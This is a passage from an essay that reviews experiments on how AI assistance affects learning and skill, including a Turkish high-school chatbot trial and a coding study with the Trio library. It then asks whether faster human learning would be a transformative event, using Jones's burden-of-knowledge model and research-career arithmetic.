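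*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and they sat a closed-book exam with problems very similar to the ones they had practised.

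The researchers assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some had only their notes and textbook. Others had a plain chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had a chatbot that was given the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. The table shows the estimated average scores out of 100.

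| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17% (uncertainty range roughly 3% to 30%), or about 0.2 SD. The chatbot that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and barely changed exam scores.

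The 17% may understate how much the plain chatbot reduced what students learned from practice, because exam scores also depend on the teacher's review and on earlier years of mathematics. If practising with a textbook normally adds ten points to the exam score, students who practised with the plain chatbot lost more than half of that benefit.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, looks into why. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". Students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and its reply was correct only 51% of the time. If the wrong answers had misled students, they should have done worst on exam problems that matched the ones the chatbot got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for logical errors, which were by far the most common, and only a weak one for arithmetic errors. If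 students did use the chatbot as a crutch, a more accurate one would not solve the problem, and might make copying more tempting.

Students whose chatbot gave hints avoided the loss and more than doubled their practice scores, but they learned no more than students with a textbook. They still believed they had done better in the exam, while students with the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had done worse. The developers in METR's study similarly misjudged their own speed.

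### Developers learning a new library

Professionals also have to learn new tools at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

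The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. During the tasks, programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors and had to fix them, while those with AI ran into one.

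Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted those with AI into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
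| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three groups averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI. They also took about 23 minutes, so they saved little or no time, while the only group that was clearly fast learned much less.

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable, and might have done well in the quiz anyway. The Turkish experiment is better evidence that the kind of help matters, because the researchers decided who got which chatbot.

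The programmers had little reason to learn Trio. They received a flat fee, were told to work as fast as they could, and might never use the library again. People who needed it for their job might have asked more questions. But Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to cause a larger loss than a chat assistant, because agents leave people with even less to do.

The pilot studies also showed how hard it has become to run a test without AI. In the first two, 25% to 35% of the people assigned to work by hand used AI despite explicit warnings. The researchers switched to another recruitment service and used screen recordings to check for AI use.

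### The rules of the exam

A study's result can depend on whether students may use AI in the final exam. Maier and colleagues found in a meta-analysis that AI raised programmers' productivity by 0.33 standard deviations. They also combined ten studies of learning to program, with 1,069 participants, and found an average effect on exam scores of 0.14 standard deviations (interval −0.18 to 0.47), which is not clearly different from zero.

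That average combines exams taken with and without AI. Where students could not use AI in the exam, the effect was −0.06 (interval −0.36 to 0.24). In the three studies where students who had learned with AI could also use it in the exam, the effect was 0.76. This is almost the same as the 0.73 that Maier and colleagues found for productivity in laboratory experiments, as one would expect if these exams measured how well people program with AI. The result for exams without AI suggests that learning with AI makes little difference on average, though the interval includes moderate gains and losses.

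Newer experiments mostly find that people who have used AI do worse afterwards without it than people who never had it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored 89% on a programming task, compared with 69% for 26 students without it. In a quiz straight afterwards, the students who had used AI scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. The students who had used AI did not forget any faster, so they had probably learned less to begin with. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. Those who had been able to ask AI for answers did worse and gave up more readily when they later worked on their own.

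How much people learn seems to depend more on how much thinking they do for themselves than on how often they ask for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. In the middle part of the experiment, some could pay a small or a larger price to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged. Every group got faster on average. The average improvement was 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive hints and 1.32 with cheap ones, but differences of this size could be chance. People who worked alone for longer before asking for a hint improved more. Once the researchers accounted for that time, the number of hints made no clear difference.

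*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a game scored by counting discs. People who did better with AI tended to do worse without it. The exceptions were people who often explained their reasoning to the AI as they played, who later did better than the group that had never had AI.

### When the AI goes down

The best evidence that people can learn by working with AI comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 people who answered customers' questions by text chat. The company gave different workers a GPT-3-based tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't have it yet. The tool suggested replies, which workers could send, edit or ignore.

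The tool raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15% on average. New workers, who began at about 1.8 problems an hour, gained much more. Those who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 an hour in two months, while those without it took eight to ten months.

But the tool might have been supplying all of that gain in performance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could check this because the tool sometimes broke down, for anything from a few minutes to a few hours. Workers couldn't prepare for these outages, and customers kept asking questions during them. If workers had learned something, they should have stayed faster than they were before they had the tool, rather than slowing to their old speed, or below it if their own skills had faded.

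Workers stayed faster when the AI tool went down. While the tool was working, chats were 10% to 15% shorter than before the company introduced it, and during outages they were 15% to 25% shorter. Workers were hardly faster than before in outages one month after they got the tool, but they were clearly faster in outages after three months. This gradual improvement looks like learning, since the tool's direct help began at once.

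The size of the gain is doubtful. Losing the tool should not make people quicker, so the larger figure for outages is probably noise, or customers had easier problems then. Some outages also affected only part of the workforce, so some of the chats counted as unaided may have had AI help. A shorter chat also isn't necessarily a better one, and the researchers had no record of whether each chat solved the customer's problem.

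Workers who followed the tool's suggestions closely in their first month later got faster during outages, while those who often ignored them did not improve. This is the opposite of what happened with the plain chatbot in Turkey, which may be because the work is different. A support worker who sends a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and can use the same approach in the next chat, whereas a student who copies the answer to an equation learns very little about solving the next one. The tool also made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, so workers kept practising without it.

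### After several months

Most of the other tests took place within two days of practice, and few experiments tested people more than a week later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that even a test after a week cannot establish that effects last for months.

For *ChatGPT as Cognitive Crutch*, André Barcaui let half of 120 university students use ChatGPT for an assignment. ScienceAlert reports that in a surprise test 45 days later, the students who had been allowed to use ChatGPT scored 5.75 out of 10 on average, while the others scored 6.85.

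In a 12-week experiment with 216 chess club members, all players received automatic tips at important moments in a game, and one group could also ask the AI for the best move (Glessmer 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*). Players who had only the automatic tips improved by 64%, while those who could also ask for moves improved by 30%, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the players who could ask for moves knew they were relying on the AI too much, yet used it more and more. Both groups had AI, so the experiment can't show whether either learned more than it would have without it.

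Results for lawyers were more mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which AI improved the documents that patent lawyers drafted. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly. AI may have helped some junior lawyers learn faster and let others avoid learning.

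The longest records cover the time before and after ChatGPT's release. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses data from ALEKS, a website for learning mathematics. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving parts of a graph on the screen. Over almost three years, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25%, again relative to graph problems, which would lower a 60% chance of a correct answer to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

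A change in teaching or in the students would not easily explain why results fell under supervision and rose without it. But the records don't show who used AI, and the interval for the 25% fall runs from 2% to 44%. Students were also finishing the same problems in much less time, which people could easily mistake for faster learning.

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, between 2018 and 2025. Users whose practice looked more AI-assisted, because they solved more problems at the first attempt and made fewer quick corrections, improved slightly less. This pattern was not clear among users who went on to elite contests that ban AI. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to support their own practice. This measure of AI use is indirect, since people may also solve more problems at the first attempt because they have become better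 programmers.

### If the AI is always there

People may soon rarely have to work without AI, just as they rarely have to work without a calculator. If so, a closed-book exam tests something they will rarely need. For some jobs, this is a good objection to such exams. A support company cares how quickly its staff solve problems with the tool, and outages are rare. AI has also become far more accurate since 2023, when a chatbot got half of the Turkish school's problems wrong, so students have less need to catch its mistakes in school mathematics.

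The reply leaves out the need to check AI's work. Suppose AI makes a mistake in 5% of tasks, and a skilled person catches 80% of the mistakes while an unskilled person catches 20%. The skilled person then misses mistakes in 1% of tasks and the unskilled person in 4%. If AI's error rate falls to 1%, those figures fall to 0.2% and 0.8%. Skill then matters less for everyday tasks, but it may still matter a lot where one mistake can ruin a year's research or harm a patient. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who used AI trailed the others most at finding errors, the skill they would need to check AI's code.

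Skills that people already have may fade too. Yao cites a study of doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After AI became available, the share of examinations without AI in which they found such growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes over the same period could have contributed. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) mentions a month-long study in which people judged new claims more accurately while talking to an AI, but became worse at judging them alone. The study had no comparison group, so people may just have grown tired of the task.

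People also need knowledge to decide what to ask for. Someone who has never heard of a statistical problem won't ask AI to check for it, and may not see why a warning about it matters. Yao cites research in which people misjudged what they knew and therefore handed the wrong tasks to AI. Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, and 37% described using AI for work that had been beyond their reach. Choudhuri argues that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judging to developers. They are poorly placed to judge work they couldn't do themselves.

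Researchers could test whether unaided skill still matters by having people learn with or without AI and then letting everyone use it in a difficult final exam. If unaided skill no longer matters, both groups should do equally well. The programming studies that allowed AI in the exam don't test this, because students who had learned without AI also had to take the exam without it.

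## Would faster individual learning be a transformative event?

Suppose AI tutors improve until they reliably double the speed at which people learn, and people keep what they have learned when they work without AI. How much society changes would then depend on how much slow learning limits it now, because faster learning can remove only those limits.

### The argument step by step

Chandar makes the case in an essay, not a formal argument, but it comes down to four claims:

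- AI makes people learn much faster.
- The gain lasts, and most people share in it.
- The time it takes to learn is one of the main things holding back what people achieve.
- Removing that limit would change society on a very large scale.

Trials of AI tutors give uneven support to the claim that AI speeds up learning. Students learned at least 2.4 times as fast in single lessons at Harvard, but perhaps 1.2 times as fast over a school year in Tennessee. There is hardly any evidence that such gains last for years or reach most people.

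Chandar's optimism comes partly from history. Over the past few centuries, people have gained more knowledge mainly by spending more years in school, and efforts to raise how much they learn per year have been much less successful. Chandar also expects learning to be good for workers in a way that other uses of AI may not be, because it adds to the tasks people can do, while automation takes tasks away from them.

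The essay therefore recommends investing in AI for learning whatever happens to jobs. If AI disappoints, workers will at least be more skilled. If it replaces many jobs, people can retrain faster. If it replaces most jobs, people will have time to enjoy knowledge for its own sake. The last point may well be true, but there the essay no longer claims that human learning drives the change.

### The burden of knowledge

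The idea that learning time holds people back comes from the economist Benjamin Jones, whose model of research tasks appeared earlier. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), Jones argues that as knowledge grows, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can study longer or specialise more. Longer study leaves fewer years for inventing, and specialists need a team to do what one person might once have done alone.

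American patents from 1975 to 1999 fit this account. Inventors' average age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Solo inventors became less likely to switch fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6% rise in specialisation per decade. The average team grew from 1.73 to 2.33 people.

The change is larger over a century. In *Age and Great Invention* (2008), Jones studied Nobel Prize winners and the inventors of major technologies. They typically began active research at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000, and they did not become more productive later in life to make up for it. Jones estimates that the later start cut a person's expected lifetime output of discoveries by 30%.

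Some of the evidence suggests that people trained longer because they needed to learn more, not because universities kept them longer than necessary. Future Nobel winners who were between degrees when a world war broke out finished their doctorates about two years later than others, so they apparently had to make up the training they missed. The age at which physicists made great discoveries fell early in the twentieth century, while quantum mechanics was replacing much of the older theory, and rose again once there was a new body of theory to master. This is only one field and one revolution, but it is what we would expect if people start sooner when there is less to learn.

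The explanation is still disputed. *Against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that research could have become less productive for other reasons, such as growing barriers between an idea and a finished product, or badly designed scientific institutions, neither of which AI tutors would fix. Jones's own figures also leave much of the decline unexplained. By a simple calculation, the typical research worker at the end of the twentieth century contributed about 30% as much to productivity growth as one at the start. If AI removed the whole delay in starting a career, that figure would rise only to about 43%.

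### A few more years of research

A scientist who trains from 18 to 28 and retires at 65 has 37 years for research. If training takes half as long, the scientist has 42 years, or 13.5% more. The table extends this simple estimate to other learning speeds.

| How fast the scientist learns | Age at start of research | Research years | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 28 | 37 | |
| 1.2 times as fast from 18 | 26.3 | 38.7 | 4.5% |
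| Twice as fast from 18 | 23 | 42 | 13.5% |
| 8 times as fast from 18 | 19.3 | 45.8 | 24% |
| Instantly at 18 | 18 | 47 | 27% |
| Twice as fast from 6 | 17 | 48 | 30% |

Chandar describes learning roughly eight times as fast for a week. Even if a scientist kept up that pace through all their education after leaving school, it would lengthen their research career by less than a quarter, because most of a career already comes after training.

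These figures weight every year of research equally. Researchers' work tends to be less important late in their careers, so a year added at the beginning is worth more than an average year. Jones's estimate that an eight-year delay reduced lifetime discoveries by 30% implies that starting five years sooner would add roughly 25%, almost twice the simple figure.

If everyone now in scientific training began learning twice as fast, the last of the additional researchers would be at work within five years. The number of researchers would then stop rising, since this is a one-off gain. If they increased research effort by 25%, and progress rose in proportion, a technology ten years away at today's pace would take eight years once they were all working. It would take longer if they partly duplicated each other's work or had to share the same laboratories.

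### Mastering several fields

People who learn faster might study just as long and learn more, as Jones's model predicts. Inventors in the model choose how broad an expertise to acquire by weighing the cost of study against the value of knowing more. When knowledge costs half as much to acquire, they learn twice as much and spend the same amount on education.

One of Jones's findings supports this. Inventors typically get their first patent at about 29 in almost every kind of technology, from furniture to nuclear equipment. In fields with more to know, they work in larger teams and specialise more, but they don't seem to start later. If faster learning has the same effect as having less to learn, it might produce scientists with broader expertise rather than younger scientists.

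The value of scientists with broader knowledge depends on how much one person gains from knowing two fields instead of working with a colleague who knows the other. In the model, an inventor's output is proportional to the breadth of their knowledge raised to some power. If the power were 0.2, doubling breadth would raise output by 15%, and if it were 0.5, by 41%. Both powers are illustrative, and there is little evidence for which is closer to the truth.

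*Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It compares the earlier publications of hundreds of scientists with how often others cited their later papers. One standard deviation more experience in a paper's exact subfield went with an 8.2% higher score on a measure of citations adjusted for field and age. One standard deviation more breadth went with a 1.8% higher score, with an interval from −4.7% to 8.8%. Citations may undervalue work that joins two fields, but these results give no reason to expect a large gain from breadth.

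There is also no clear evidence that AI has started to produce scientists who work across a wider range of topics. Nee and colleagues also examined almost 48,000 papers from 2010 to 2025. Teams grew by 37% between 2010 and 2022, while individual papers covered a slightly narrower range of topics. After 2022 these trends did not change systematically, and subfields that already used AI heavily did not diverge from the rest. Individual scientists' work looked slightly broader in 2023 to 2025, but the difference shrank when the researchers compared a fixed number of papers per person. Three years is also a short time to learn a second field, do research in it and publish.

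*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that agents already make it easier to enter an unfamiliar field, because they can translate its terms and help a newcomer ask sensible questions. But someone who uses an agent to work in a second field may never learn that field. The research can be just as useful, but then AI has sped it up by supplying knowledge, not by helping the person learn faster.

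### Lost talent, retraining and poorer countries

A larger gain could come from people who would otherwise never become researchers. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Bell, Chetty and colleagues calculated that the United States would have about four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from less wealthy families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families.

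Better teaching would recover only some of the missing inventors. Mathematics scores at about age eight explain less than a third of the gap in invention between richer and poorer children. Children were also more likely to become inventors if they grew up around inventors, which better teaching doesn't provide. If AI teaching recovered a third of all the missing inventors, the total number of inventors would double. This estimate is generous, because early scores explain very little of the gap in invention between men and women. It also assumes that AI helps the children who are behind, whereas in the Sierra Leone trial the stronger students gained most.

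Faster retraining would affect far more people. Chandar notes that about 60 million Americans, a third of the workforce, change jobs each year, and imagines an engineer becoming a lawyer without years of study. The essay doesn't estimate the benefit, but a hypothetical example suggests its size. If one in ten of those people needed a year of full-time retraining and AI halved it, the country would gain three million years of work annually, or about 1.7% of the total. The benefit would be larger if many people now stay in their jobs because retraining takes too long, or if automation forces many more to change jobs.

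The history of American schooling offers a rough guide to what faster learning could do for poorer countries. *Rising Education Levels Provide Diminishing Economic Boost* (2020) reports that the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz attribute about a quarter of the growth in American productivity between 1947 and 2000 to rising education. Productivity grew by 2.3% a year, so education added nearly 0.6 percentage points a year, which made workers about 36% more productive by the end of the period. If AI brought the same gain to a country whose workers now produce a tenth as much per hour as workers in the richest countries, they would produce about 14% as much. That would matter a great deal to people there, but it would close only a small part of the gap.

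### Practice, degrees and growing up

Even these gains may not arrive, because most students in the tutoring trials made little use of AI when it was optional. This seriously weakens any claim about society as a whole, but it matters less for research, which depends on a small number of people who mostly chose their subject and want to learn it. Schools can build AI into lessons, as the Sierra Leone trial did, but they then need teachers to run those lessons.

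The limits of memory are harder to overcome. People need repeated practice, and they remember more when they spread it over days or weeks than when they do it all at once. Koedinger and colleagues (2023) analysed 1.3 million practice attempts and found that a typical student needs about seven attempts at a skill to reach 80% accuracy. Students differed a lot in how much they knew at the start but surprisingly little in how fast they improved, which might suggest a natural limit on how fast people learn.

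That conclusion looks less secure now. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) fitted the same model to nearly all of the same data. When they used only each student's first ten attempts at a skill, the estimated differences in learning speed more than doubled in the typical dataset. If speeds really differ that much, better teaching might raise them too.

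Practice would still be a bottleneck. If it takes half of study time and AI only makes explanations faster, Amdahl's law means that people can learn at most twice as fast. AI could raise that limit by choosing better exercises and giving feedback sooner. Spacing slows mastery of one subject much more than progress through a whole degree, because a student can study something else while waiting to practise a topic again. The need for spacing also casts some doubt on Chandar's week, since the essay doesn't say how much of the material stayed in memory months later.

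Credential requirements can also keep fast learners from starting work sooner. A medical student who has learned everything by the third year still has to complete the course, and many professions require a licence. Universities and licensing bodies could replace fixed periods of study with exams that people take when they are ready, and Chandar expects institutions to adapt. Even if the rules stay the same, students could use the spare time to learn more, which would again lead to scientists with broader knowledge rather than longer careers.

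Research would gain more from faster learning in children than in adults, but the gain would take longer to arrive. A six-year-old who starts school now would normally begin research in about 2048. If the child learned twice as fast throughout, they could begin in about 2037, at the age of 17, if universities and employers allowed it. The gain would be larger because the most talented "lost Einsteins" are mostly still in school or not yet born.

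### If AI does the work first

These delays matter so much because AI is improving quickly. A student who begins ten years of scientific training in autumn 2027 and learns twice as fast will finish in 2032. In June 2026 Amodei still expected AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields within a year or two. Even if that forecast is several years too early, AI could be doing most of the work the student trained for by the time they graduate.

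Even without such a forecast, faster human learning compares poorly with AI. METR's best guess is that progress at Anthropic is already about 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI. Making all scientific training after 18 instantaneous would give scientists only 27% more research years. The first figure covers a single AI company and the second covers all of science, so they are not strictly comparable. But improvements in AI can also spread faster, because a company can copy a better model onto thousands of machines in a day, while every person has to learn separately.

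The objection assumes that AI will require less and less from its users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest study of this question so far, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

An AI model read each session and rated how well the person understood the task, on a scale from novice to expert. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a program has to enforce can count as an expert without being able to program. The model also judged whether the session had succeeded, and the strictest measure of success required hard evidence such as passing tests.

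| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Success with hard evidence | 15% | 28% to 33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% |

These rates compare people doing similar work of similar value in the same month. Experts also got more out of each instruction, with a typical request leading Claude to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice.

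Knowledge still mattered a great deal in early 2026, but most of the benefit came from reaching an intermediate level. Moving up from novice nearly doubled the rate of verified success, while further expertise raised it by less than a fifth. This is encouraging for faster learning in one way, because if a working knowledge is enough to direct an agent well, a person might acquire it in several fields in the time it now takes to master one. The last years of a long training may also be less useful than they were, which would favour shorter degrees even without faster learning.

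However, the ratings may overstate the benefit of expertise, because the same kind of AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person, so someone whose session went badly may have looked like a novice. The study also left out agents that run without a person in the conversation, where human knowledge probably matters least.

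Programming skill already seems to matter much less. Software professionals succeeded in 34% of the sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. A lawyer who spent three years learning to program so they could automate some legal work would have gained little over one who asked an agent to do it. Anthropic suggests watching whether the benefit of understanding the task also shrinks, since that would mean models have begun to supply the judgment people now provide.

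Until that happens, better AI can make human learning more valuable. In Jones's model of research tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and two thirds of spending on people, 13.5% more human research makes a field progress 8.6% faster today. If AI became almost infinitely good at its own share of the tasks, the human tasks would limit progress, and the same increase would make the field progress 13.5% faster. The benefit disappears only when AI takes over the remaining tasks as well, so faster learning could be most valuable to research shortly before then.

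The effect of faster learning also depends on which tasks are left for people. AI has been weakest at judging which projects are worth doing, and scientists learn to do this partly by watching projects succeed or fail over several years. A tutor can describe old cases but can't make new experiments finish sooner. None of the tutoring trials tested whether AI helps people develop this judgment.

A common reply to the objection is that people will have to understand what they oversee, however capable AI becomes. In *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research*, Hayati, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 researchers who work across several fields. The researchers used AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, but found its answers hardest to check in the subjects they knew least about, which were also the ones where they needed those answers most. Someone who could learn the basics of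 a new field in weeks would be much better able to check them.

The reply is a good reason to keep learning, but it doesn't show that faster learning would transform society. In that future, AI would cause most of the change, and educated people would guide it, correct it or decide what it is for. Their work could be extremely important without making growth any faster. Some checking may also require little understanding. Computer checks confirmed Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release, before anyone fully understood it.

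AI could also weaken people's reasons to learn. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models good decisions as requiring both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to know how bonds work and how much risk they can take. Studying provides both, and some of the general knowledge spreads to other people. If an AI agent gives accurate advice about each person's situation, people study less and add less to the general knowledge they share. In the model's worst case, that knowledge eventually disappears, even though each person chose sensibly.

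That outcome is possible in theory, but Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure how likely it is. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that it happens only if people cut their efforts sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people passing on what they know. There are early signs of the mechanism, though. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that programmers ask and answer fewer questions on the public website Stack Overflow now that they can ask AI.

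In the same model, better ways of sharing general knowledge, such as AI that teaches, always leave people better off. The harm comes from agents that answer a person's particular question and make study unnecessary. Companies may not be able to provide one kind of AI without the other. Chandar, who wants them to build AI that helps people learn, accepts that new AI models have tended to improve at almost everything at once. An AI that can explain legal work well enough to train a lawyer may also be able to do much of that work.

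### Printing and mass schooling

Earlier changes in how people learn were large but took effect slowly. According to Chandar, a book cost about as much as a small farm before printing. Economists studying whole economies had found no effect from the printing press, but Dittmar (2011), in *Information technology and economic change*, compared individual cities and found one. European cities with a press before 1500 grew 60% faster over the next century than otherwise similar cities, and they had not been growing faster beforehand.

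Dittmar's summary for VoxEU puts the growth advantage of cities with printing presses at 21 percentage points in a century when the average city's population grew by 30%. A city that grew by 51% instead of 30% over the century would have grown only about 0.15 percentage points faster each year. Migration may account for some of this difference, and population growth doesn't capture much of what printing did for religion and science. Printing may well have transformed Europe, but people would have seen little of that in their incomes in any one decade.

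Mass schooling worked faster, but still took generations. American secondary schools went from educating a small minority of teenagers to educating most of them in about 30 years, and Goldin and Katz note in *The Legacy of U.S. Educational Leadership* that Europe was at least several decades behind. The effect on growth came later, as those teenagers gradually replaced less educated older workers. Hulten and Ramey cite evidence that rising education has contributed less to American growth in recent decades.

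AI tutors could spread faster than schools did because they don't need a new building or a newly trained teacher for each class. If they delivered in ten years the whole productivity gain that Goldin and Katz attribute to education between 1947 and 2000, productivity growth would rise by 3.1 percentage points a year. With the 1.7% that came from everything else, total growth would be 4.8% a year, about twice the usual rate, before falling back after the decade. A transformative event is usually defined as a tenfold rise in growth, which would mean 23% a year.

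Goldin and Katz's estimate may leave out some of what educated people went on to invent. But even if education had caused all of the productivity growth in those 53 years, and AI produced the same growth in ten, productivity would grow by only 12.8% a year.
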